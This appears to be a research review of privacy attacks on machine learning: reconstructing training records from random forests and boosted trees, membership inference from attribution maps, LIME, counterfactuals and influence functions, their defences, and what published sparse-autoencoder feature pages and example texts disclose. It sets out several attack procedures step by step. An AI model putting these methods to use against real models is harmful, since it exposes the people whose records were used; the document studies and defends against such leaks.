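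Forests that predict poorly can also leak their training data. Ferry and colleagues found no relation between how well a forest predicted new cases and how well DRAFT reconstructed its data. On COMPAS, the forests trained on 100 records predicted only 58% of new cases correctly, yet DRAFT recovered their training data perfectly.

### What bagging hides

To find out why bagging leaves some error, Ferry and colleagues gave the solver the true records and asked only for the most likely counts of each record in each leaf. They then built the worst table consistent with those counts, filling every undetermined cell incorrectly. Even this table was much closer to the full training set than DRAFT's normal output, so the attacker's main difficulty is working out which records trained which trees.

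Bagging limits how strongly a forest can depend on any one record, and earlier work had proved that this amounts to a weak form of differential privacy. Consistent with this, knowing some records in full hardly helped DRAFT reconstruct the remaining ones. When the attacker already knew some attributes of every record, however, DRAFT made fewer mistakes on the other attributes. Ferry and colleagues suggest that bagging protects whole records (rows) but not attributes (columns). If so, an attacker who knows everyone's age and occupation could reconstruct their incomes more accurately.

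### Forests trained with differential privacy

*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to forests with a formal privacy guarantee. The training software picks every split at random without looking at the data. It uses the records only to count how many of each class reach each leaf, and then adds random noise to the counts. All trees use the same records, so they share the privacy budget ε, and with *T* trees the noise in each count averages about *T*/ε in size. That is 2 with 10 trees and ε = 5, and 30 with 30 trees and ε = 1, compared with a training set of 100 people.

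The attacker knows ε and the method, which developers generally disclose. The solver now treats the true counts as unknowns too. The noise in each leaf is the published count minus the true count, and the solver searches for the table that makes these differences jointly most likely. The noise is independent from leaf to leaf, but the true counts in all the trees must fit a single set of records, so the solver can remove part of the noise by enforcing that fit.

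Gorgé and colleagues used the same three datasets and 100-record samples, with 1 to 30 trees, depths of 3, 5 and 7, and ε from 0.1 to 30. The table shows the share of wrong cells for trees of depth 5.

| ε | Adult, 10 trees | COMPAS, 10 trees | COMPAS, 30 trees | Credit, 10 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 29% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 19% | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 25% | 18% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% | 9% | 16% |
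| 30 | 11% | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

The two baselines are random guessing and DRAFT run on the same forests with the true counts. The second shows how much of the remaining error is due to the noise. At very small ε, the noise made the attack much worse than DRAFT. By ε = 5 or 10, values that many practitioners consider protective, most of that difference had disappeared.

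More trees do not always help the attacker, because each tree gets a smaller share of the privacy budget, which makes its counts noisier. On COMPAS with depth 5 and ε = 5, the error was 18% with one tree, 7% with ten and 25% with thirty. The attacker doesn't need to know the size of the training set. When the attack estimated the size from the noisy totals, its errors were usually similar, though more runs failed to finish.

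Gorgé and colleagues conclude that the only forests fully robust to their attack predicted no better than a model that always gives the most common answer. Their detailed results contain a few exceptions, all with either one tree or 20 to 30 trees, which beat that model on the training data and gave the attacker no measurable advantage.

The single-tree exceptions offer little reassurance. On the credit data, the attack on one tree of depth 3 at ε = 30 got 32% of cells wrong, which is worse than guessing. But the tree's counts have almost no noise, so it still reveals nearly exact totals. It tests few attributes, and the solver presumably fills in the others arbitrarily. A score no better than guessing shows that this reconstruction was poor, but the tree may still have leaked something.

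### Population statistics or individual records?

Differential privacy protects individual records but not facts about the population, as Dwork's example of the smoker illustrates. If most people in the COMPAS data have few prior convictions, a forest can reveal that, and an attacker who writes "few prior convictions" in every row will be right most of the time without learning anything about a particular person.

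Neither baseline separates facts about the population from facts about individuals. The random guesser draws on which values are possible but not which are common, so an attacker who learned only population-wide patterns would beat it. DRAFT with true counts has access to both kinds of information. A better comparison would take 100 other people from the same source, pair their rows with the real training set in the same way, and count the differences. If that gave an error of, say, 12% on COMPAS, most of the drop from 21% to 7% would reflect population-wide patterns. Gorgé and colleagues do not report such a test.

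For ordinary forests without bagging, this objection has little force. Population statistics cannot produce a table that matches 100 particular people in every cell.

With noise, the answer depends on ε. At ε = 1, the attack beat guessing by only 5 percentage points for ten trees of depth 5 on COMPAS and 2 on the credit data, and population statistics might explain all of that gain. At ε = 5, the privacy guarantee rules out very little, since it allows an attacker in the coin-flip game to tell whether someone was in the data with up to 99.3% accuracy.

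The allowance for each record also adds up over the whole table. Each record may change the probability of any published forest by a factor of up to e^ε, so the forest can carry up to about 1.44 × ε bits per training record on average. That is 1.4 bits at ε = 1 and 7.2 bits at ε = 5, compared with the 15 yes-or-no columns in a COMPAS row. So a forest can satisfy differential privacy at ε = 5 and still contain a good part of its training set. Gorgé and colleagues show that an attacker can get useful information out of such forests, which the definition alone does not establish. It is unknown how much of that information concerns individuals.

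### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but trains them one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) attacks boosted trees in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. The attacker is a participant who follows the protocol and only analyses what the system sends it.

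Boosting software computes two sums for each leaf that can leak training data. *G* is the sum of each record's predicted probability *p* minus its correct label (0 or 1), and *H* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). Before the first tree, the model gives every record the same starting probability. If this is 0.5, as it often is, each record adds 0.25 to *H*, so a leaf with *H* = 1 holds four records. The number of positive cases is the number of records times *p*, minus *G*, so if *G* is also 1, one of the four is positive. An attacker can therefore get the same class counts from the first tree that a random forest stores openly. For each later tree, a solver assigns the records to leaves so that the sums match the real ones as closely as possible, which narrows the range of each attribute.

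Di Gennaro and colleagues tested five federated systems with 100 trees on two medical datasets. They recovered 73% to 87% of the values in a stroke dataset, and up to 96% for its five most important attributes. In a smaller diabetes dataset, they recovered 54% to 73%. A recovered measurement counted as correct if it was close enough, such as within about four years of a patient's age in the diabetes data. These percentages are hard to compare with DRAFT's. Some of the recovered stroke "patients" were also synthetic, because only 5% of people in the data had had a stroke and the researchers added artificial cases to balance the classes. If they balanced them fully, nearly half of the records were synthetic.

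At the strictest setting, differential privacy reduced the attack's success on the diabetes data from 73% to 54%, but the model's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

These experiments do not cover a boosted model that one organisation trains and publishes. The method could well work on such a model, because in one of the five systems each participant trains a complete model on its own data and sends it to the others, so the attacker has much the same access as someone who downloads a published model. Membership inference also works on centrally trained boosted trees. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports a small test on shopping records in which its attack identified about ten times as many members as earlier methods when no false positives were allowed.

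### Which defaults matter

Scikit-learn's standard forest has 100 trees, no depth limit and counts stored in every node, and it normally uses bagging. The stored counts matter most of these settings, because DRAFT cannot run without them. Ferry and colleagues leave open whether an attack could succeed if the attacker knows only that each leaf held at least one record of the predicted class. Removing the counts may make a forest less accurate, because it then has to take a simple vote instead of averaging the class proportions in its leaves, as forests usually do. Gorgé and colleagues add that auditors often need the counts. IBM's library for differentially private forests already publishes only a noisy winning class for each leaf. Gorgé and colleagues modified the library for their experiments, and their attack would need changes to work on its normal output.

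Limiting the depth of trees reduces how much each one reveals about the training data. Without bagging, the reconstruction error for trees of depth 2 levelled off above zero however many trees the forest had, whereas the training data could be fully reconstructed from forests of unlimited depth.

Bagging is worth leaving on, since turning it off made a mostly correct reconstruction perfect. But if bagging is the only protection, an attacker will probably still recover most of a small training set. A developer can remove the counts from a finished model before release, but adding bagging requires retraining the forest.

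## Do explanations of single predictions give away training records?

Unlike a random forest's file, an explanation of a single prediction usually contains no counts of training records. If a lender uses a neural network to reject a loan application, the applicant may get an attribution map of her own application, which shows nobody else's details. The map can still leak some information about the training data, because networks often behave differently on records they were trained on, and the attribution scores reflect that difference. Explanations that show training records disclose data much more directly.

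### How a gradient depends on the training data

The simplest attribution map is the gradient. For a model *c* and a record *x*, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ(*x*) = ∂*c*/∂*x*ᵢ

A gradient explanation scores each feature by how fast the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. Suppose a model multiplies an applicant's income by 3 and her debt by −1, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of approval, *p*. Each feature's score is then its weight times *p*(1 − *p*). An applicant on the decision boundary, where *p* = 0.5, gets scores of 0.75 for income and −0.25 for debt. An applicant with *p* = 0.99 gets about 0.03 and −0.01, because a small change in her income hardly affects a near-certain decision.

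Training raises the model's confidence in the correct labels of its training records, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. A network that overfits does this even for odd records that it would otherwise get wrong. New records get no such treatment, so more of them lie near the boundary, where gradients are large. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this difference into a membership attack:

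1. Submit a record to the model and get its attribution map.
2. Compute the variance of the map, Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)², where φ̄ is the average score.
3. Guess that the record was in the training set if the variance is at or below a threshold τ.

In the loan example, the variance is 0.5 on the boundary and less than 0.001 at *p* = 0.99. The attacker chooses τ by training a few "shadow" models on similar data and finding the threshold that best separates those models' members from non-members. With three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as with the best possible threshold, which a real attacker would not know.

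### Where the attack works

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. For each dataset, they drew four samples, trained a network on half of each sample, and attacked all four networks. They repeated this process 25 times, for a total of 100 attacks per dataset. Half of the records tested in each attack came from the network's training data.

| Dataset | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Better than guessing? |
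|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The networks for Adult and Hospital barely overfitted, and even attacks that used the model's error failed on them. The gradient-variance attack also failed on the image networks, which overfitted badly, so overfitting does not explain the whole pattern. Gradient variance differs so much between images that a single threshold cannot separate members from non-members.

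Leakage also depends on the number of features. In tests on synthetic data with fewer than about 100 features, gradient size was almost unrelated to whether a record was in the training data. A relationship appeared at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 features, then weakened as the network began failing to learn the task. The exact range depended on the network's size.

### What the explanation adds

Shokri and colleagues also trained attacks on combinations of the explanation, the model's confidence scores and its loss, which measures the error on the correct label. Each combination did only as well as the strongest of its components alone. They found no evidence that the explanation revealed anything more to an attacker who already had the loss.

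The loan model suggests why. Its weights are the same for every applicant, so the variance of a map depends only on *p*, which anyone who can see the model's confidence already knows. A deep network is more complicated, but its gradient also partly reflects its confidence.

How much an attribution map adds to what an attacker can learn about the training data depends on what else the attacker can see. It adds the most when a service returns a decision and an explanation but hides the model's confidence, because the explanation then reveals some of the withheld information. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the loss and the gradient, so publishing attribution maps reveals practically nothing more about the training data.

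Many later studies do not isolate how much the explanation itself adds to an attack. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations and found that many also changed the attack method when they added the explanation. One of their examples is an attack by Liu and colleagues that alters the pixels an explanation marks as important or unimportant and measures how the model's confidence falls. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training-set members in a typical CIFAR-100 test. But a version that divided up the image without using an explanation also did much better than older attacks, so part of the gain came from altering the images.

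### SmoothGrad and LIME

Some explanation methods use many points around the input instead of a single point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. When Shokri and colleagues tested SmoothGrad maps, neither the threshold attack nor a network trained on the maps did better than guessing.

Shokri and colleagues attribute this resistance to the noisy copies, which look unlike real data. The model never learned how to behave on such inputs, so the average contains less information about its behaviour on the record itself. They consider this a flaw, because a faithful explanation of a model that has memorised a record should reflect the memorisation. They base this argument on how the method works and did not measure how much faithfulness it loses.

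LIME queries the model on many altered copies of a record and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Each explanation took several seconds to compute, so the test was small. It used only the Purchase and Texas data, with models trained on 1,000 records, attacks on 2,000 records, and 20 repetitions. The attack on LIME did no better than guessing. However, the gradient attack also failed on Purchase at this size, so only the Texas result suggests that LIME leaks less than gradients.

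Shokri and colleagues conjectured that methods of this kind are not vulnerable to membership inference. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, have since attacked LIME successfully by using more of the explanation than its variance. LIME's formula has a list of coefficients *e* and a constant *b*. For a suitably scaled record *u*, they estimate the distance to the decision boundary as

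distance = |*e* · *u* + *b* − 0.5| / ‖*e*‖

In LIME, *e* · *u* + *b* approximates the model's confidence in its prediction. As with gradients, the explanation reveals a number that the service was meant to hide.

The attacker first calibrates the attack on as few as 30 records whose membership they already know, which someone who contributed part of the training data would have. After that, the attack needs one query per person. Hamdache and colleagues report success rates of up to 0.95. Their calibration makes the attack about equally accurate on members and non-members, so if 0.95 is an accuracy, the attack wrongly flags about one non-member in 20. Stricter tests allow one false flag per 1,000 non-members.

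### Calibrating the attack to each record

A single threshold fails on images because some images produce large gradients whether or not the model trained on them. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, solved this by comparing each image only with itself, following the approach of Carlini and colleagues:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples, some with the target image and some without it.
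2. Compute the image's attribution map in each model and add up the absolute values of its scores.
3. Fit one bell curve to the totals from models that trained on the image and another to the totals from models that did not.
4. Compute the total for the real model and see which curve makes it more likely.

The new attack was tested on vision transformers, a type of image network, that had been pretrained on public pictures. The goal was to identify the 10,000 images used to fine-tune them. On CIFAR-10, using maps that multiply each gradient by its pixel value, the old threshold attack identified 0.12% of the fine-tuning images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the same as guessing. The new attack identified 9.3%. It identified about 20% on a set of food photographs, although that figure varied widely between runs, and 2.2% on CIFAR-100.

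Even models that overfit little can be vulnerable. A network for German traffic signs was 99.9% accurate on new images, but the attack identified 0.9% of its training images, nine times the rate of guessing. Maps from Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and noisy copies of the input, leaked much less than plain gradients on every dataset.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that the explanation attack also beat a similar attack based on the loss, which identified 5.4% of members. This is in tension with the finding that explanations reveal nothing beyond the loss. But the comparison covered only one model and one explanation method, and they did not test whether combining the two signals helps.

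The attacker needs the record, similar data and the computing power to fine-tune dozens of models. Huang and colleagues' procedure trains shadow models on the target record with its label, so an attacker who doesn't know the label would have to guess it, although they describe the attack as not needing the true label.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy covers attribution maps automatically, because anything computed from a differentially private model without going back to the training data has the same guarantee as the model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with differential privacy and repeated their strongest attack. The table shows the share of members the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the networks' accuracy on new images.

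| ε | CIFAR-10: members caught | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: members caught | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 9.0% | 96.1% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| 8 | 0.40% | 96.6% | 0.16% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 96.5% | 0.12% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 96.2% | 0.13% | 77.3% |

At ε = 8, the networks were more accurate than without privacy, probably because the noise reduced overfitting. Stronger privacy reduced accuracy on harder tasks. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 91.6% without privacy to 84.1% at ε = 1 and 75.2% at ε = 0.5. The results also depend on extensive pretraining on public images, which the privacy guarantee does not cover. A hospital that trains a network from scratch on its own records would probably lose more accuracy.

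Huang and colleagues did not test whether the explanations remained useful. *Explanations Leak* (2026) notes that differential privacy may make explanations less useful and the model less accurate.

### DeepLeak

Other defences change only the explanation, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested such defences on 15 explanation methods and three image datasets. They first built a stronger attack, which trains a network to recognise training records from their explanations alone. For methods with adjustable settings, the defence searches for settings that leak less, such as dividing an image into fewer, larger regions. For the others, it caps extreme scores, sets weak ones to zero and adds random noise.

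The table shows the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for five of the methods. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Anchors finds a few parts of the image that are enough to preserve the prediction, and ProtoDash shows representative examples.

| Method | CIFAR-10: default | With defence | With DP training | Traffic signs: default | With defence | With DP training |
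|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute values) | 5.2% | 0.06% | 0.32% | 5.8% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.34% | 0.70% | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.39% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 21.5% | 0.13% | 18.5% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0.00% | 13.8% | 53.0% | 0.00% | 14.2% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% | 80.8% | 0.00% | 67.4% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the defences reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, but some methods still leaked heavily. Even with its defence in place, Anchors revealed 14% of members on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100.

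The high default figures need caution because the attack's strength depended on where its non-member training data came from. Trained in the usual way, with members and non-members from the same source, the attack caught only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. It became much stronger when the non-members came from a different kind of data, but an attack trained like that can learn to tell one kind of image from another, which is easier than telling members from non-members. This might explain why Anchors still appeared to leak so much from models trained with differential privacy. But the privacy settings were weak, with ε between 8 and 10, so the guarantee does not rule out a real leak of that size.

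The attacker in the main experiment also held part of the model's real training data, and the researchers reported the best of 20 runs. These choices suit a worst-case audit. In a further test on CIFAR-10 where the attacker had none of the training data, the attack still identified 0.9% to 9% of members, depending on the explanation method.

### What the defences cost

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their defences reduce an explanation's utility by no more than 3.3% on average. They measure utility by sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, and count lower sensitivity as better. The 3.3% is the average increase in the eight of 45 cases where sensitivity rose, and the largest increase was 8.4%.

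In most of the other cases the defences made explanations more stable, which is an improvement by this measure. But an explanation that gives every pixel the same score for every image would be perfectly stable and useless. On CIFAR-100, the defence for gradient maps cut leakage from 18.8% to zero and sensitivity by 98.7%. The drop in sensitivity could mean that the map is clearer or that it has hardly any information left. The researchers also tried a measure of faithfulness, but dropped it because its scale varied too much between methods. Their results show that the defences stop this attack, but not how well a doctor or loan officer could still use the explanations.

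These defences carry no formal guarantee either. For example, if a service draws fresh noise for each request, an attacker may be able to request the same explanation many times and average the noise away. *TIER* (2026) instead changes how the model is trained. It penalises the model when its confidence falls unevenly as important pixels change, which is the signal that the attack by Liu and colleagues relies on. This penalty lowered the attack's success on five datasets with seven attribution methods.

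### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been $4,000 higher. The size of that change roughly measures her distance from the model's decision boundary. If training has pushed the boundary away from the training records, people whose records were used in training should need larger changes than people whose records were not.

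The effect varies greatly. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the best version of this attack identified 5.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% on one credit dataset. Several tests on Adult and on diabetes data performed close to random guessing. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brain-wave recordings from 58% to 77%.

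Hamdache and colleagues found that members sometimes need smaller changes than non-members, depending on the data, the model and how the software searches for a counterfactual. Their attack therefore uses its calibration records to determine which group needs smaller changes. They also extended the attack to images, where a counterfactual may blur a few regions until the prediction changes.

Some counterfactuals can disclose data without any attack. A method called NICE starts from a stored record that is similar to the applicant's but received a different decision, then combines values from the two. If the stored records are the training data, the counterfactual may show the applicant part of another customer's record.

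### Explanations that show training records

Influence functions explain a prediction by pointing to the training records that affected it most. For a prediction on *y*, the influence of a training record *x* is

*I*(*x*) = loss on *y* of a model trained without *x* − loss on *y* of the actual model

Some explanations show the few training records that most influenced a prediction, in either direction. A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker can submit a person's record and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, that person's record was certainly in the training data.

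Shokri and colleagues tested explanations that show the most influential training records, using simple models trained on about 2,000 records from the Adult dataset, the Hospital dataset and a set of dog and fish photographs. When each explanation showed five records, 21% of training records in Adult, 24% of the photographs and 63% of records in Hospital appeared in the explanations of their own predictions. Gradient maps had revealed nothing useful about Adult or Hospital. As the training set grew, the share of records exposed this way fell slowly, but the number rose.

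An attacker who has no candidate records can try to collect the whole training set. Random queries do not get far, because a few unusual records influence almost every prediction and keep coming back. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids records it has already found. It works on models like the loan example, which convert a weighted sum of features into a probability:

1. Query a random point. The service returns the most influential record, A, and its influence score.
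2. Query nearby points for which A is still the most influential record, and use the scores to work out the weights of the model trained without A.
3. Find the points where that model and the actual model make the same prediction. A has no influence there.
4. Choose the next query from those points. The service has to return a different record, B. Repeat, keeping the influence of every known record at zero.

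With two features, the points in step 3 form a line, and with three they form a plane. Each recovered record removes one dimension from the space the attacker can still search, so the number of features limits how many records the algorithm can find. The photographs had 2,048 features each, more than the number of training records, and the algorithm recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 records. It recovered about 92 of 2,000 records from Adult, which has 104 features, and about 81 from Hospital, which has 127.

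The near-complete recovery required special access. Each photograph's features were the outputs of a public image network, so the attacker would have to submit chosen feature values directly or construct images that produce them. The attack would also take about 3.7 million queries, at 2,048 per record, which a service could easily notice or limit.

A less demanding method is to submit each revealed record as the next query. This recovers a group of records that lead to one another through their explanations, on average about 8% of the training set for Adult and 11% for Hospital. About three quarters of the records in Adult never appeared as an explanation for any other training record, so this method could not reach them.

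### Who is most exposed

Unusual records have more influence on a model, so influence functions return them as explanations more often. The table gives the share of records in each group that appeared among the five records the service showed to explain their own predictions.

| Dataset | Group | Share of data | Group revealed | Whole dataset revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | Pictures with birds | 0.6% | 84% | 24% |
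| Hospital | Children under 10 | 0.2% | 100% | 63% |
| Hospital | Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% | 63% |
| Adult | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% | 21% |
| Adult | Black | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| Adult | Under 20 | 5% | 1% | 21% |

Some of these groups are tiny. Children under 10 make up about four of the 2,000 patients in a Hospital training set, so their figure is only rough. The exceptions in Adult show that being in a minority is not enough to expose someone. The model there predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Almost nobody under 20 does, so young people are easy to predict as a group and no single young person's record matters much. The people most at risk are those whose records don't fit a general pattern. In these datasets, they were often, but not always, members of small groups.

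Explanations can help people from minority groups challenge an unfair decision. If an explanation shows training records, it may help them by exposing other people from the same groups.

### Prototypes and stored neighbours

ProtoDash and similar methods explain a prediction by showing a few typical cases, called prototypes. If the prototypes come from the training set, everyone who sees the explanation sees training records. The zero for ProtoDash in the DeepLeak results means that the attack could no longer tell from the explanation whether the submitted image was in the training set. It doesn't measure the risk to people whose records appear as prototypes.

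A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the stored cases most similar to the one submitted, which makes it easy to target a particular person. Someone who knows a patient's age, sex and admission date can submit a made-up record with those values and may get back the patient's real record, including the diagnosis.

Differentially private training does not protect the training records that an explanation displays. Its guarantee covers anything computed from the model alone, but influence functions, prototypes and stored neighbours retrieve the records they display from the training data. These explanations can disclose records even when the weights are already public, because the weights do not normally include the records. Example texts attached to a language model's features can disclose training data just as directly. A developer can avoid the problem by drawing examples from public data,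 synthetic records or people who have consented. Prototypes and neighbours can use such substitutes, but an influence function has to refer to the data that shaped the model.

### Attacks on the person who asked

Some attacks that researchers describe as reconstruction from explanations target the user's input instead of the training data. The victim is the customer who received the explanation, and the attacker is someone who later obtains a copy, perhaps through a data breach or because the customer shared it.

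Shapley values are a common target. They divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, by averaging what each feature adds when features join in every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, this comes to

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

If a linear regression's weight for age is 2, the average age is 40 and a customer's Shapley value for age is −12, her age must be 34. Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi recovered inputs to linear regression this way.

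In Luo and colleagues' attack on more complex models, the attacker submits many of their own inputs to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then applies what they learned to someone else's report. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this worked on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and important features and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

Duddu and Boutet tried to infer a sensitive attribute, such as a person's race or sex, from an explanation. They trained a classifier on explanations of predictions about people whose attribute they knew, and it did better than a classifier given only the model's predictions. The attack still worked when the model did not use the sensitive attribute, because other features correlated with it. A company can therefore remove race from its model and still reveal a customer's race through the explanation.

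Explanations can also help reconstruct images. Zhao and colleagues did this more accurately with a prediction and its attribution map than with the prediction alone, because the map shows where things are in the image.

Methods that reconstruct an input from its explanation become attacks on training data if someone publishes explanations of training records, such as attribution maps of the X-rays that a medical model learned from. If the explanation is of a customer's input, differential privacy in training does not help, because that input is not in the training data. The company and the customer then have to keep the explanation as confidential as the input.

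## What do released feature dictionaries and their example texts reveal?

Most published feature dictionaries come with example texts that anyone can read without mounting an attack, so the release directly discloses any that are private. Developers also compute the dictionary's weights, labels and statistics from text, but it is much less clear what an outsider could recover from these.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

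At each layer, a language model computes an activation for every token, often a list of a few thousand numbers. An SAE rewrites one activation, *x*, in two steps. With *E* for the encoder's weights and *D* for the decoder's, the equations in *Gemma Scope* are

*f*(*x*) = σ(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *D f*(*x*) + *b*

The encoder computes a score for every feature, and σ sets the score to zero unless it exceeds that feature's threshold. The decoder holds one direction per feature, a list of numbers the same length as the activation. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results. *a* and *b* are fixed offsets, and *x* − *x̂* is the residual.

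Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and every threshold is 4.5. For *x* = (3.5, 4), the scores are 3.5, 4 and 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.3. Only the third score exceeds 4.5, so *x̂* is 5.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.18, 4.24), and the residual is (0.32, −0.24).

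Training minimises the squared size of the residual plus a penalty λ for each active feature. Using the third feature alone gives a total of 0.16 + λ. Using the first two together would reproduce *x* exactly and give a total of 2λ, so the third feature alone gives the lower total whenever λ is above 0.16. The penalty therefore favours leaving out small details.

### Which text each part comes from

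A release can involve four different bodies of text: the model's training data, the SAE's training data, the text the examples come from, and the prompts used to produce any attribution graphs.

| Part of the release | Text it comes from | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | The SAE's training text, run through the model | Common patterns in that text, and what the model learned from its own data |
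| Feature labels | Usually the example texts, summarised by another language model | Names and topics in the examples |
| Activation statistics | Usually the same corpus as the examples | How common a topic is |
| Top-activating texts | The example corpus | Passages, word for word |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt | The prompt, and the features behind the model's answer |

### What public feature pages show

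Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as an open-source research platform with a public database of features, activations, explanations and attribution graphs. The site hosts dictionaries from many groups and gives each feature its own page. The table lists the source of the example text for four of these dictionaries. Every example passage is 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

| Model | Text that trained the SAE | Text for the examples | Passages |
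|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | 24,576 |
| Pythia-70M | The Pile, duplicates removed | The Pile, copyrighted parts removed | 32,768 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Gemma Scope) | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data | The Pile, copyrighted parts removed | 36,864 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Goodfire) | Probably LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10,000 |

For the GPT-2 small SAE, Neuronpedia lists OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as the source of both the training data and the example texts. Many of those pages are presumably under copyright. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so Neuronpedia's Pythia examples may well come from the models' training data. This reveals little, because the Pile is public and Pythia is already known to have been trained on it.

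Google has not published the text used to train Gemma Scope. The example passages come from the Pile, so they are not evidence of what Gemma was trained on. Neuronpedia's page details can mislead readers about this. The page for a Gemma feature about data privacy lists the Pile in the field that Pythia pages use for the SAE's training text, which contradicts the paper *Gemma Scope*.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its Llama 3 feature dictionary using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that this dataset produced the most effective features for chat applications. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the company's later dictionaries build on that work. Neuronpedia illustrates the larger one with passages from the same chats.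 These passages expose the users who wrote the messages, but they don't show what Meta trained Llama on.

Researchers could already obtain these conversations, so feature pages reveal little more to anyone willing to download and search them. But the pages sort the fragments by topic, and Neuronpedia lets visitors search 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels. This lets someone look for conversations about an illness without downloading the dataset or writing code.

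Even short text fragments can identify people. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, published a page of the text that most strongly activates a direction found with an older statistical method. The page includes fragments of news stories and web pages, one of which gives a man's surname and age. Removing copyrighted works from a corpus does not remove personal details.

Published examples can also add up to a large part of the sample they come from. If the Gemma dictionary showed ten passages for each of its 16,384 features, it would have 163,840 examples drawn from only 36,864 passages. Some passages would appear many times and others never, but most of the sample could end up online. This does no harm when the sample comes from the Pile, but a hospital that illustrated a dictionary with its own notes could come close to publishing them.

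A larger corpus would not protect the most unusual texts, because publishers typically pick the passages that activate a feature most strongly as examples, and only a handful of passages may activate a rare feature.

### Labels

Language models write most feature labels. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the model the 24 tokens around each strong activation and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes in the output. The label summarizes this text, so it can repeat a name that appears there. For example, Neuronpedia labels one Llama feature as occurrences of the word "Pike" and its variations, which could refer to a fish, a road or a surname. A label containing a rarer surname might by itself reveal that a particular person appears in the example texts.

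However, a label is weak evidence about the training data. The Goodfire dictionary has a feature that one model labelled "fictional AI assistant" and another labelled as instructions and formatting cues for chatbot roleplay. Both labels are guesses from a few passages, and neither shows where the model being studied learned the pattern.

Labelling can also disclose text before anything is published. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the label for the Gemma data-privacy feature. A company that labels private examples with another company's model sends them to that company, even if it later publishes only the labels.

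*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method that finds the tokens that activate a feature without using example texts. It works on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what one part of the network computes. WeightLens compares a feature's encoder direction with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary and selects the tokens that match unusually well. It then adds tokens from strongly connected features in earlier layers, runs the model on each candidate, and keeps those that activate the feature.

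WeightLens's descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. A publisher with private text could therefore use WeightLens to label such features safely. But if the model's weights are public, withholding the example texts does not hide what such a feature is about. WeightLens recovers only single tokens from the vocabulary, not passages.

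### Activation statistics

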